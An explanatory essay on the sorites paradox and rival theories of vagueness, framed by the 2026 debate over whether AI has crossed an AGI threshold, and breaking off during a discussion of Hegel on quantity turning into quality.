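# Thresholds in Gradual Change: How a Continuous Process Can Contain a Qualitative Event, and How to Tell Whether AI Has Crossed One

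## What is puzzling about crossing a threshold step by step?

AI systems improve release by release, and some people now say that they have passed a threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was reasonable to feel that the "AGI era" had begun. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he also said AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment. According to Information Age, he said AGI was created at "about this time", but nobody has named a step that everyone else accepts as the one that created it.

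Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability comparable to a human's, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. People disagree about a more exact definition. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a narrower definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. Because this leaves out physical work and most whole jobs, a system could meet it without meeting OpenAI's definition.

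The underlying puzzle is much older than computers. A process can move in steps that are each too small to matter and still end somewhere different in kind. A man with a full head of hair goes bald, and a child grows up. Each of these contains a qualitative event, which is a change within a gradual process after which the system has a property or pattern of behaviour that it lacked before. But no single step seems to have made the difference, and it is hard to see how a long series of such steps could have made it either.

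### The argument of the heap

Historians usually credit the first version of this puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name, *sorites*, comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers, preserved this version: if two is few, so is three, and so on up to ten. As Walton (1996) recounts in *The Argument of the Beard*, Diogenes also recorded that people called Eubulides "the Eristic", a man who argues to win. The Sceptics later used the argument against the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

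In the version with grains of wheat, one grain does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, because a single grain is too little to turn a non-heap into a heap. If two do not, three do not. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap, which is false. The argument also runs backwards. A million grains make a heap, and taking one away never destroys a heap, so a single grain is a heap.

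Not every gradual process supports an argument of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions:

1. There must be a sorites series for the word, a finite row of cases in order along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. For "tall" the dimension is height; for "old" it is age.
2. Neighbours in the row must differ only slightly, or not discernibly at all.
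3. The word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

The second condition matters because of a feature that the philosopher Crispin Wright named *tolerance*. A word is tolerant if a very small difference on the relevant dimension never changes whether it applies. "Heap" looks tolerant of one grain and "tall" of one millimetre. "Prime number" is not tolerant, since adding 1 to 7 gives 8, which is not prime.

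Philosophers write the argument in three forms, and the differences between them matter. Let F(n) stand for "n grains do not make a heap".

The conditional form starts from F(1) and adds 999,999 premises: if F(1) then F(2), if F(2) then F(3), and so on up to "if F(999,999) then F(1,000,000)". The only rule of inference is *modus ponens*, which takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Anyone who wants to stop the argument has to give up that rule or reject at least one of those premises, and each looks as good as the one before it.

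The inductive form replaces the list with one general premise:

- F(1).
- For every n, if F(n) then F(n + 1).
- Therefore, for every n, F(n).

This looks easier to resist, because a person can reject the general premise without saying where it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports an independent reason to reject it, from the logician George Boolos. In the entry's example, the premises are that a one-day-old human is a child and that a child is still a child one day later. Taken strictly, the second premise implies that if a one-day-old is a child, then so is somebody 36,500 days old, which nobody believes. Perhaps people accept the premise because they hear it as a loose generalisation, like "people have ten toes", which allows the odd exception, whereas the mathematical premise allows none.

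So why not reject it and go home? Because of the line-drawing form:

- F(1).
- It is not the case that F(n) for every n.
- Therefore there is some n such that F(n) and not F(n + 1).

The only premises here are the two ends of the series, and both are obviously true. But the conclusion is that some exact number of grains doesn't make a heap and one more grain does. In classical logic, rejecting the inductive premise is equivalent to accepting this conclusion, because denying that "if F(n) then F(n + 1)" holds for every n means that for some n, F(n) is true and F(n + 1) is false.

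The first two forms imply that nothing ever changes along the series, however long it is, while the third implies that there is an exact last case before the change. A competent speaker therefore seems both forbidden and required to draw a line. Theories of vagueness disagree about how to resolve this conflict, and some accept that there is a hidden last case.

In a less formal version, the *forced march*, someone takes a speaker through the series step by step and asks whether each pile is a heap. She says that one grain is not a heap, and neither are two. At some point she will want to change her answer, and wherever she does, she will have treated two nearly identical piles differently. Anyone who has to say which version of an AI model was the first AGI is in roughly the same position.

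AI is an imperfect match for the heap, though. Public releases make a poor sorites series, since one model can be much better than its predecessor. Copies of a single model saved during training come closer, because each training step changes the model only slightly. Even then, AI ability has many dimensions, and it is not clear which of them, or what combination, determines whether "AGI" applies. The third condition is the most troublesome. Everyone agrees that a million grains make a heap, and people agree that a pocket calculator is not an AGI, but they disagree about whether any existing machine clearly is one. People arguing about whether AGI has arrived may therefore disagree about where the line falls, or about whether AI has come anywhere near it.

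### Vagueness and ambiguity

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald". Picasso clearly was bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but some people are in between, because nothing in our use of the word fixes an exact number of hairs. Other words have borderline cases too. In an experiment mentioned in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagreed with one another, and were inconsistent themselves, about whether an elevator is a vehicle.

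Some cases are borderline only relative to a method. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese may be able to settle it by calculating his body mass index. An *absolute* borderline case is one that no possible inquiry would settle. Weighing and counting will not reveal the smallest number of grains that can make a heap, because the problem is in the question itself.

Two people arguing over an absolutely borderline case should both become agnostic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness, someone who concedes that a ferry is borderline seaworthy concedes that he does not know it is seaworthy. Not all philosophers accept this. Wright holds that there are no definite borderline cases, so nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline, and Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers will readily draw a sharp line between yellow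 and orange.

Still, people can conclude too soon that there is no fact of the matter. Anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer. Someone who dismisses the question of whether an AI system is generally intelligent as having no answer may be making the same mistake, and would have to show that no further test could help.

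Ambiguity is a different defect. An ambiguous word has several meanings. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring, of any age, or it can mean a young person. A speaker can clear this up by saying which she meant, and she stays within the ordinary use of the word. She cannot clear up the vagueness of the second meaning in the same way. If she announces that by "child" she means anyone under eighteen, her listeners will take her to be adopting a special sense for a special purpose, since "under eighteen" is not among the things that the word already means. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes a dissenting view, on which the vagueness of words is itself a kind of ambiguity, one expression standing in relation to many.)

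"AGI" is both ambiguous and vague. OpenAI's Charter and One Useful Thing define it differently, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that its meaning has shifted since the time when only technical papers used it. Two people who disagree about AGI may have different definitions in mind, which they can find out by asking. But each definition also has borderline cases. For example, it is unclear how much work counts as "most economically valuable work" or how little supervision makes a system "highly autonomous."

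### Two opposite mistakes

The first mistake is to infer from the lack of a sharp line that there is no difference. Logic textbooks call this the continuum fallacy, the line-drawing fallacy or the argument of the beard. Walton traces the last name to Robert Thouless, who in 1930 described a man asking how many hairs make a beard. If his opponent says that thirty do but twenty-nine don't, he can ridicule the idea that one hair matters. If she refuses to name a number, he can claim that beards and bare chins are really the same. Nobody is fooled by this argument about beards, but Thouless thought people were fooled by it when they cared about the subject. His example was a man who attacks the distinction between capitalists and workers by asking whether a worker with 25 pounds in the bank is a capitalist.

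The mistake in its simplest form, in a version Walton takes from the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, is to argue that a large difference of degree is not large because it consists of many small ones. This ignores that small differences add up. There may be no essential difference between 499 grains of sand and 500, but, as LibreTexts' *Slippery Slope Fallacies* points out, it does not follow that one grain is no different from five billion. In the AI debate, people make this mistake when they note that each model is only a bit better than the last and conclude that nothing important has happened.

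Walton thinks it is usually proper to ask for a definition. The request becomes a trick when someone demands more precision than ordinary words have and then complains that any precise answer is arbitrary. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, had claimed AGI without specifying a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. That objection was reasonable, because people can say what would count as evidence for AGI without giving an exact threshold, just as they can say what would count as evidence for a beard without knowing the minimum number of hairs.

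The converse mistake is to infer from a clear difference that there must have been a jump. It is related to black-or-white thinking, which leaves out the middle ground between extremes. A man who starts with 100,000 hairs and loses ten a day will have none after 10,000 days, or a little over 27 years. He has certainly gone bald, but he lost the same number of hairs every day, so there was no jump.

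The line-drawing argument proves at most that there was a last day on which the word "bald" was not true of the man. It doesn't prove that there was a jump, because nothing special need have happened on his scalp that day. Similarly, the best AI systems of 2026 can do things that those of 2020 could not, but this alone is no evidence that some release or training run contained a sudden leap. Whether one did depends on how the ability grew in between, which we can't learn by comparing the two ends.

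### Three things that people call a threshold

Much of the confusion comes from the fact that "threshold" covers three different things.

A *natural threshold* is a value of some quantity at which a system's behaviour changes abruptly, whatever words people use for it. At ordinary pressure, water stays liquid as it cools from 20 °C to 1 °C, but normally starts to freeze at 0 °C. A *semantic boundary* is the point, if there is one, where a word starts or stops applying along a series of cases, such as the point at which a man who is losing his hair becomes bald. A *stipulated line*, such as the voting age, is a cut-off that people set by decision, for example in a law, a contract or a test.

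A good way to tell these thresholds apart is to imagine that people change where they draw the line. If all English speakers started calling very cold water "ice", water would still freeze at the same temperature. If they started using "bald" more strictly, some men would no longer count as bald, even though their hair hadn't changed. If a parliament lowered the voting age from 18 to 16, many 16- and 17-year-olds would become voters overnight without being any more mature.

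This is why "has it crossed?" is three questions. For the water, the question is what state it is in, which anyone can check with a thermometer. People can be wrong about the answer, and the change can happen with nobody watching. For the balding man, the question is whether the word "bald" fits. Counting his hairs helps up to a point, but two people may know the exact count and still not know whether to call him bald, even if neither is missing any fact about his head. For the voter, the question is whether the case meets a rule, and a birth certificate is enough to answer it.

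A stipulated line can be arbitrary without being unreasonable. Walton quotes the logician Ward Fearnside, who says that the ages at which people may start school, marry, join the army, vote and stand for the United States Senate are all matters of convenience, which does not make them unfair. But it would be a mistake to assume that such a line marks a sudden change in the people who cross it, for example that they gain political judgement on the day they become old enough to vote.

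The three can coincide. A rule may forbid lorries on a frozen lake until the ice reaches a certain thickness, chosen because thinner ice breaks. But they don't always coincide, so answering one of the questions does not answer the others. With AGI, the natural question is whether the behaviour of AI systems changes abruptly at some level of training or ability. The semantic question is whether "general intelligence" is now the right description of any of them. Brockman was addressing this question when he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", in a remark from The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The third question is whether a given system satisfies a criterion that somebody wrote down beforehand. A pass mark can settle that quickly, even if the ability behind the score grew smoothly and the word "intelligence" is still vague.

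## Does a vague word have a boundary somewhere?

An imaginary row of 1,001 adult men is numbered from case 0 to case 1,000. Case 0 measures 200 cm, and each man after him is half a millimetre shorter than the one before, so case 500 measures 175 cm and case 1,000 measures 150 cm. For an adult man, case 0 is clearly tall and case 1,000 clearly is not. But anyone who accepts that case 0 is tall, and also accepts all 1,000 premises of the form "if case n is tall, then case n + 1 is tall", must conclude that case 1,000 is tall.

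Nearly everyone who has worked on the problem thinks this argument is flawed, but they disagree about what the flaw is. Their theories fall into four main families. We can compare them fairly by applying each to the same row and seeing how it treats the premises and case 500, whom we can suppose to be borderline.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists hold that "tall" has a sharp boundary and that nobody can find out where it is. Suppose the last tall man is case 490, at 175.5 cm. Then the premise "if case 490 is tall, then case 491 is tall" is false and the other 999 premises are true, so the argument fails at that step. Case 500 is not tall, though he would be if the boundary were at case 510. Either way, there is a fact about whether he is tall, and he is borderline only in the sense that nobody can know it.

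The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held a view of this kind in the third century BC, and its best-known modern defenders are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. Its great attraction is that it leaves logic unchanged. On this view, every statement is either true or false, a principle called *bivalence*, and the line-drawing form of the paradox is a sound argument with a surprising conclusion.

But if nobody chose to put the boundary at case 490 rather than case 491, what put it there? Williamson answers that meaning *supervenes* on use: if two communities are disposed to use a word in exactly the same way, it has the same meaning in both, and so the same boundary. Everyone's readiness to call one man "tall" and another "not tall" helps to fix the boundary, and if these habits drift, the boundary may move too. How use fixes the boundary is too complicated for anyone to work out, and Williamson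 compares it to the weather months from now, which nobody can predict.

Critics object that speakers sometimes seem exactly as reluctant to call case 500 "tall" as to call him "not tall", and ask how their habits could then make him one rather than the other. Williamson replies that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, because a statement is false whenever nothing makes it true. If speakers' habits are evenly balanced, nothing makes "case 500 is tall" true, so it is false and he is not tall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the sorites, philosophers still dispute whether this reply works.

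Williamson uses a *margin-for-error principle* to explain why nobody can discover the boundary. When our knowledge is inexact, we can know that someone is tall only if people of very slightly different heights are tall too. Suppose someone judges by eye that a tree is at least ten metres high. If the tree is exactly ten metres, she is right by luck, because she would have said the same of a tree one centimetre shorter.

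If anyone knew that case 490 in the row was tall, case 491 would have to be tall as well, and he isn't. So nobody knows that case 490 is tall. If the margin is twenty cases, or one centimetre, case 470 is the last man anyone can know to be tall. The borderline cases are the forty men from case 471 to case 510. The first twenty are tall and the other twenty are not, but nobody can know this about any of them.

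The usual complaint is that this view solves one mystery by adding several. The boundaries are unknowable, and so is the full pattern of use that fixes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the function from use to boundary must also be unknowable, not just unknown, because the only way to recognise the right function would be to check that it gave the right boundaries, which nobody can do. Sorensen instead explains the ignorance by arguing that nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true or false, so an inquirer has nothing to detect. That avoids the appeal to use, but leaves unclear in what sense the statement has a truth-value at all.

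Another objection concerns attitudes weaker than knowledge, such as fear. Hartry Field denies that a man can rationally fear that he has just passed the threshold into old age. If there were such a threshold, this fear should make sense, just as it would make sense for him to fear that he had just missed a train if he didn't know the timetable.

Epistemicists have a reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness puts in terms of bets. Suppose someone bets against each man in the row, in turn, being the last tall one. She must lose one bet, because if she won them all, the row would never pass from tall to not tall. With 200 serious candidates, each has on average a 0.5% chance of being the last tall man. That is small enough to ignore in any single case, which may be why each premise looks certain, but rounding it down to zero all 200 times leads to a contradiction.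 This explains well why the premises are tempting. It is weaker as an argument for hidden boundaries, because it assumes that some particular bet must lose, which opponents deny.

### Supervaluationism

Most philosophers think vagueness comes from meaning, not from ignorance. Supervaluationists such as Kit Fine (1975) and Rosanna Keefe think the way we use "tall" leaves its meaning partly unsettled. David Lewis called this semantic indecision, because a vague word could have many exact meanings and nobody has tried to choose among them.

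Each acceptable way of making the choice is a *precisification*. Suppose a precisification of "tall" can put the last tall man anywhere from case 400, at 180 cm, to case 600, at 170 cm. There are then 201 precisifications. A cut-off at case 50 is not acceptable because it would exclude men of 197 cm, and anyone who drew the line there would not be using "tall" in its English sense.

A sentence is *super-true* if it is true on every precisification and *super-false* if it is false on every one. Supervaluationists equate truth with super-truth, so "case 300 is tall" is true. "Case 500 is tall" is true on 101 precisifications and false on the other 100, so it is neither true nor false. Yet "case 500 is either tall or not tall" is true, because on each precisification he is one or the other.

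The premise "If case 500 is tall, then case 501 is tall" fails on only one precisification, the one on which case 500 is the last tall man, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for every premise from case 400 to case 600, so 201 of the 1,000 premises are not true, but none of the 1,000 is false. The general claim that every premise holds is still false, because exactly one premise fails on each precisification. For the same reason, "there is a last tall man" is true on every precisification, although no man is the last tall man on all of them.

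Many people find this hard to accept. Normally, if it is true that somebody in a room stole the purse, then it is true of some particular person that he or she stole it. Supervaluationists have to accept an existential claim, a claim that something of a certain kind exists, without any true instance. They answer by distinguishing two statements that are easy to confuse. They accept "It is true that some man is the last tall man" but reject "There is some man of whom it is true that he is the last tall man." Only the second statement would mean that "tall" had a sharp boundary.

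The distinction is clear enough, but the supervaluationist can seem to retract what she has just said. She and the epistemicist both assert the sentence "there is a last tall man", but she then adds that she doesn't mean there is a sharp threshold. Fine defends the logic by treating vagueness as a feature of how we represent things, not of the things themselves. Keefe grants that these results are counterintuitive but thinks they are worth accepting because the theory as a whole does better than its rivals.

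Michael Tye has a different worry. If a sentence has several possible meanings, we normally ask the speaker which one she intends before we call it true. Even if the sentence would be true whichever meaning she picked, it is not obviously true before she picks one.

Supervaluationism also departs somewhat from classical logic once the language contains the word "definitely", meaning "on every precisification". The inference from "case 500 is tall" to "case 500 is definitely tall" is valid, because whenever the first is super-true, so is the second. In classical logic, anyone who can infer B from A can also assert "if A, then B". That step fails here, because on a precisification that makes case 500 tall, he still isn't definitely tall, so "if case 500 is tall, then he is definitely tall" is not true. Williamson pointed out that proof by contradiction has a similar problem.

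He also argued that supervaluationism conflicts with a seemingly obvious principle about truth, that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Case 500 is either tall or not tall. By the same principle, if he is tall, then "he is tall" is true, and if he is not, then "he is not tall" is true. One of the two sentences is therefore true, so there is no gap between truth and falsity. To keep the gap, supervaluationists give up the "if and only if" and hold only that each side follows from the other.

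### Degrees of truth

Perhaps "case 500 is tall" doesn't have to be either completely true or completely false. Joseph Goguen and Lotfi Zadeh developed fuzzy logic, in which a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Nicholas Smith defends a theory like this partly because baldness comes in degrees. If John is balder than Jo, it is natural to think that "John is bald" is truer than "Jo is bald".

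Let "case n is tall" be true to degree 1 − n/1,000. Case 0 gets 1, case 500 gets 0.5 and case 1,000 gets 0. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz supplied a rule for conditionals. If A is true to degree a and B to degree b, then "if A, then B" is true to degree

min(1, 1 − a + b).

A conditional is completely true if its second part is at least as true as its first. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between the two parts' degrees of truth. In this row, "he is tall" is 0.001 less true of each man than of the man before him, so each of the 1,000 premises is true to degree 1 − 0.001 = 0.999.

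If a sentence is true to degree a and a conditional is true to degree 0.999, the rule guarantees only that the conclusion is true to a degree of at least a − 0.001. One such loss is too small to notice. After 1,000 of them the guaranteed degree is 0, and "case 1,000 is tall" is completely false, even though no premise is badly wrong. This explains well why the argument persuades people. They treat "very nearly true" as "true", and the error is negligible in one step but adds up over a thousand.

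Whether the fault lies in the premises or in the reasoning depends on what counts as a valid argument. If validity means that completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion, the reasoning is valid and the fault lies in premises that are slightly less than completely true. Kenton Machina suggested instead that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as the least true premise. By that standard *modus ponens* is invalid, because at the second step two premises true to degree 0.999 lead to a conclusion true to degree 0.998.

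Degrees of truth cause problems when sentences are combined. On the usual rules, if A has degree a, "not A" has degree 1 − a, and "A and B" has the lower of the degrees of A and B. "Case 500 is tall" has degree 0.5, so "case 500 is tall and not tall" also has degree 0.5, though it looks like a contradiction. "Case 500 is tall and case 400 is not" is a worse problem. Case 400 is five centimetres taller than case 500, so it is hard to see how the sentence could have any truth in it. But "case 400 is not tall" has degree 0.4, so the rules give the whole sentence degree 0.4.

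Dorothy Edgington's alternative keeps the degrees, which she calls *verities*, but makes them behave like probabilities. On her account, the verity of "A and B" depends on how A and B are connected, as well as on the verity of each. "Case 500 is tall and case 400 is not tall" has verity 0, because no precise line could make both parts true. "Case 500 is tall or not tall" has verity 1, as classical logic requires.

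Edgington's diagnosis of the paradox resembles a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket is 99.9% certain to lose, but it is certain that they won't all lose. Someone who combines the beliefs about each ticket has to add up their small uncertainties. Edgington applies the same rule to verity. In a valid argument, the conclusion can fall short of complete truth by as much as all the premises' shortfalls combined, but no more. Here 1,000 premises each fall short by 0.001, which adds up to 1, so the argument can be valid and each premise almost completely true while the conclusion is completely false. By the same arithmetic, "there is a last tall man" has a verity of 1, while each claim that a particular man is the last has a verity of only 0.001.

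Stephen Schiffer doubts that vagueness works like probability. Suppose that Donald is borderline old and borderline bald. If each had a probability of 0.5 and they were independent, the chance that he was both would be 0.25. But Schiffer thinks that we should be just as confident that Donald is old and bald as that he is old. Łukasiewicz's rule for "and" matches Schiffer's view of Donald but gives the wrong answer about cases 400 and 500, while Edgington's rule gives the right answer about those cases but 0.25 for Donald.

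Assigning degrees of truth also requires a reason to give case 500 a score of 0.5 rather than 0.47. One suggestion, which goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1907, is to base the scores on how people's judgements vary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a threshold for "tall" that varies randomly, with an average of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man's score is the probability that his height exceeds the threshold, so case 400 gets 0.5 and case 500 gets about 0.16. This gives the scores a source and replaces the straight line from 1 to 0 with an S-shaped curve. But the scores measure how likely people are to apply the word, and a further argument is needed to show that this likelihood is a degree of truth.

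### Contextualism

Other philosophers think the boundary moves, like the horizon. Someone walking toward the place where the earth meets the sky will never reach it, because the horizon shifts as she walks, but she would be wrong to conclude that it is infinitely far away.

Hans Kamp, who introduced this approach in 1981, took the context to be the set of things that a speaker has already accepted. Suppose she has just agreed that case 500 is tall. She can hardly refuse to call case 501 tall, since he looks exactly the same. So "if case 500 is tall, then case 501 is tall" is true when she considers it, and so is every other premise of that form. But the general claim that they all hold is false, because accepting it would force her to call the same man both tall and not tall. On Kamp's account, then, a general claim can be false without a single false instance, which many people find as strange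 as the supervaluationists' last man.

Diana Raffman's 1994 version describes a speaker on a forced march along the row. The speaker says "tall" many times and then switches at some point, say at case 520, much as a drawing of a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit. When she calls case 520 "not tall", she also becomes disposed to say "not tall" of case 519, case 518 and perhaps everyone back to case 480, although she called those men tall a minute earlier. So she would never, at any one time, call case 519 "tall" and case 520 "not tall".

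Whether case 500 is tall therefore depends on when one asks. He is tall by the standard in force when she first passes him, but not by the one in force after the switch. Raffman thinks that the general premise is false and that people confuse it with the true claim that two neighbours get the same verdict whenever someone considers them *as a pair*.

Delia Graff Fara argued that the boundary depends on the speaker's purposes. Someone who wants a tall cherry tree for her garden has no reason to spend effort distinguishing two trees of almost the same height. For her purposes they are the same, so either both count as tall or neither does. According to Fara, there is a sharp boundary at every moment, but it is never between the two things the speaker is comparing. Whichever premise she examines is therefore true while she examines it, and some other premise is false. This makes Fara an epistemicist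 of sorts. She agrees with Williamson that nobody can locate the boundary, but she thinks this is because it moves away from whatever cases a person is comparing.

The most direct objection is to hold the context fixed. Jason Stanley noticed that a word like "too" requires the same reading in both clauses. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", both people have to be tired at the same time. The argument can therefore be put as "If that man is tall, then that one is too, and if he is, then that one is too", and so on down the row. The word "tall" occurs only once, so it seems unable to shift. Raffman replies that one can say "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", where "big" occurs once but plainly applies by different standards. Mark Sainsbury keeps the context fixed another way, by presenting the premises in random order, so that the speaker never meets two neighbours in succession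 and feels no pressure to adjust.

Contextualists may also have changed the subject. The argument about the 1,001 men would be just as puzzling if nobody ever walked along the row. Describing what speakers do on such a walk may explain why they find the premises attractive without explaining what is wrong with the argument.

Raffman later gave up the idea that vagueness consists in shifts of context. She argued that a vague word has several permissible stopping places even when the context is completely fixed. One competent speaker stops saying "tall" at case 480 and another at case 530, and neither has made a mistake. Case 500 is tall on the second speaker's way of using the word but not on the first's. Each way of using the word has a stopping place, so each makes some premise false. Unlike a hidden boundary, a stopping place is arbitrary, and a speaker who stops elsewhere is not wrong.

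### Experiments on borderline cases

These theories make claims about how people use words, so one way to check them is to ask people. In 1999 Nicolao Bonini and colleagues gave questionnaires to 652 students at Italian universities. They asked 320 of them for the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and the other 332 for the greatest height at which it is false. In one trial the averages were 178.30 cm and 167.22 cm. The gap of about 11 cm would run from about case 434 to case 656 in the row.

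Bonini and his colleagues thought this supported epistemicism. In their view, people believe there is a sharp boundary, aren't sure where it is, and would rather withhold the word than misapply it. But a supervaluationist would predict the same gap, because on that theory a man in the middle is neither truly tall nor truly not tall. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) tried to separate the two explanations in *The Psychology of Vagueness*.

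They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″. For each man the students marked four sentences as "true", "false" or "can't tell", in an order that varied from one sheet to the next. The sentences were that he is tall, that he is not tall, that he is tall and not tall, and that he is neither. The interesting man is the one of 5′11″, or about 180 cm. These were the answers to the two simple sentences about him:

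| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |

Of the 76 students, 67.1% called "he is not tall" false, but only 46.1% called "he is tall" true. The two figures would match if people called a sentence true exactly when they called its negation false. The percentages also imply that 34 students called "he is tall" false and 51 called "he is not tall" false, so at least nine must have rejected both sentences. Alxatib and Pelletier count this preference for denial as evidence that people leave a gap between "tall" and "not tall".

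An epistemicist could answer that cautious people say "false" when they are unsure. But so few people chose "can't tell", the cautious answer on offer, perhaps because they dislike admitting ignorance. Alxatib and Pelletier think responses to the contradictory sentence are evidence against this explanation, because cautious people should reject that sentence too, and many didn't. Paul Égré and Jérémy Zehr mention several studies in which people readily accepted "tall and not tall", or "neither tall nor not tall", as descriptions of somebody of middling height.

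This is awkward for most of the theories. "Tall and not tall" is false wherever the hidden boundary is, false on every precisification, and has an Edgington verity of 0. In Łukasiewicz's logic it is half true at best. Contextualists may say that the standard shifts mid-sentence, and some logicians have concluded that a borderline sentence can be both true and false. But people may mean that the man is tall in one way and not in another, which is not a contradiction. Ripley (2011) stresses that a theory of vagueness predicts nothing about such answers without added assumptions about how people understand the questions. He judged two of the theories he examined to be in a better position than the rest, but expected that choosing between them would require more data.

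Researchers have also tested whether the order of the cases matters. Raffman predicted *hysteresis*, or dependence on history: someone who has switched from "blue" to "green" and then turns back should go on saying "green" of shades she called "blue" on the way out. She and two psychologists ran an experiment that confirmed this. In *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) tested for the same effect and mainly found the opposite, which they call enhanced contrast. People tended to switch names early, whether they were moving from green to blue or from blue to green. Both results suggest that the same shade can get a different name depending on what came before it, as contextualists expect, but they differ on the direction of the effect.

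### Higher-order vagueness

Twilight is the borderline between day and night, but it is no easier to say when twilight begins than when day ends. Vagueness about where borderline cases start and stop is called higher-order vagueness. It is a problem for anyone who tries to avoid a sharp line between "tall" and "not tall" by putting a borderline zone between them, because the zone has two edges that seem as sharp as the line it replaced.

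This is a serious problem for supervaluationists. With the 201 precisifications above, "case 400 is tall" is true and "case 401 is tall" is not, so a difference of half a millimetre determines whether the sentence is true. The standard reply, which Keefe develops, is that "admissible" is vague too. Some precisifications are clearly admissible, some clearly aren't, and some are in between. But the words we use to explain what makes a precisification admissible will also be vague, and so will the words that explain those, so no one can ever state exactly when a sentence is true.

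Degree theorists replace one boundary with a great many. Even if the claim that case 500 is tall is half true, it seems absurd that it should be true to degree 0.5 exactly. Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". This is less of a problem if the numbers are only a model. A polygon models a circle better as it gains sides, although every side is straight. But there is still a problem at the top of the scale. On the straight-line assignment, case 1 is already not completely tall, at 199.95 cm, which is silly. If instead cases 0 to 400 all have degree 1 and the slope begins after that, case 400 is the last completely tall man. Smith responds that our use of "tall" does not single out one assignment of degrees, so several are equally acceptable.

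Epistemicists face this problem too, although they already accept one hidden line and can accept more. On the earlier figures, the last man whom anyone can know to be tall is case 470. Knowing that one knows requires a further margin, and if that margin is also twenty cases, nobody can know that they know of anyone beyond case 450. Each further "know that they know" lowers the limit by another twenty, and after 25 layers not even case 0, the man of two metres, is left. So if the margins stay that wide, it is in a sense not perfectly clear that he is tall. Few people will worry about the 25th layer, but clarity still comes in layers even on a theory with perfectly sharp boundaries.

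For contextualists, the difficulty is saying when it stops being permissible to apply a vague word. A speaker on a forced march may stop saying "tall" at case 480 or at case 530, but she is wrong if she still says it at case 900. Raffman answers that "borderline tall" has several permissible stopping places, just as "tall" does. But we can then ask where the permissible stopping places for "borderline tall" end.

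Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion. Nobody describes people as borderline borderline tall, but defenders reply that hardly anybody says "a million million" either, and that phrase makes sense. In his more recent work, Fine has tried to remove the edges by giving up the idea that any particular case is borderline in itself. He argues that a person judging every man in the row must suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no particular man about whom she must suspend it. The indeterminacy belongs to the row as a whole. This is attractive, but Fine has to deny a theorem of classical logic, the long conjunction "case 0 is tall or not tall, and case 1 is tall or not tall, and so on". Williamson objects that much innocent reasoning would be lost too.

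### The clear cases

In 1979 Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler drew a more drastic conclusion from the paradox. They argued that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. On that view case 0 isn't tall, so the paradox's first premise is false. The view also implies that there are no heaps, no bald men and no rich people, which hardly anyone has been willing to accept.

The four main theories all agree that case 0 is tall and case 1,000 is not. If the last tall man is case 490, then case 0 is nearly 25 cm above the boundary, so we can know that he is tall even after allowing any reasonable margin for error. He is also tall on every admissible precisification, "He is tall" is true to degree 1, and a speaker who refused to call him tall would be making a mistake rather than exploiting a shift of context. The same is true of case 1,000, with "not tall" in place of "tall".

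None of these verdicts depends on first finding the cut-off. The same is true of whether a machine is generally intelligent. To show that it clearly is or clearly isn't, people need evidence that it is far enough from the disputed middle, and finding the exact boundary would add nothing to a case that was already clear.

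## How can small steps produce a change of kind?

The row of 1,001 men contains no natural threshold, because nothing special happens to anyone's height where "tall" stops applying. Cooling water does have one at its freezing point, where one of many equal steps has a much larger effect than the rest.

### Quantity into quality

The most famous general answer comes from the German philosopher Hegel, writing in the early nineteenth century. He argued in *Science of Logic* that a thing's quantity can vary within a certain range without changing what kind of thing it is. At some point it becomes a different kind of thing, and a new range begins. He called a series of such points a "nodal line".

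Hegel thought people were too quick to explain a change by calling it gradual. They imagine something shrinking until it disappears and feel they have understood its disappearance. Hegel objected that "in fact nothing is explained thereby", because having less of a thing is not the same as having none of it. *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (Burbidge, 1997) quotes his best example: "Water in cooling does not become hard little by little". The point is fair, since even slush is a mixture of ice and liquid water, not a substance halfway between them.

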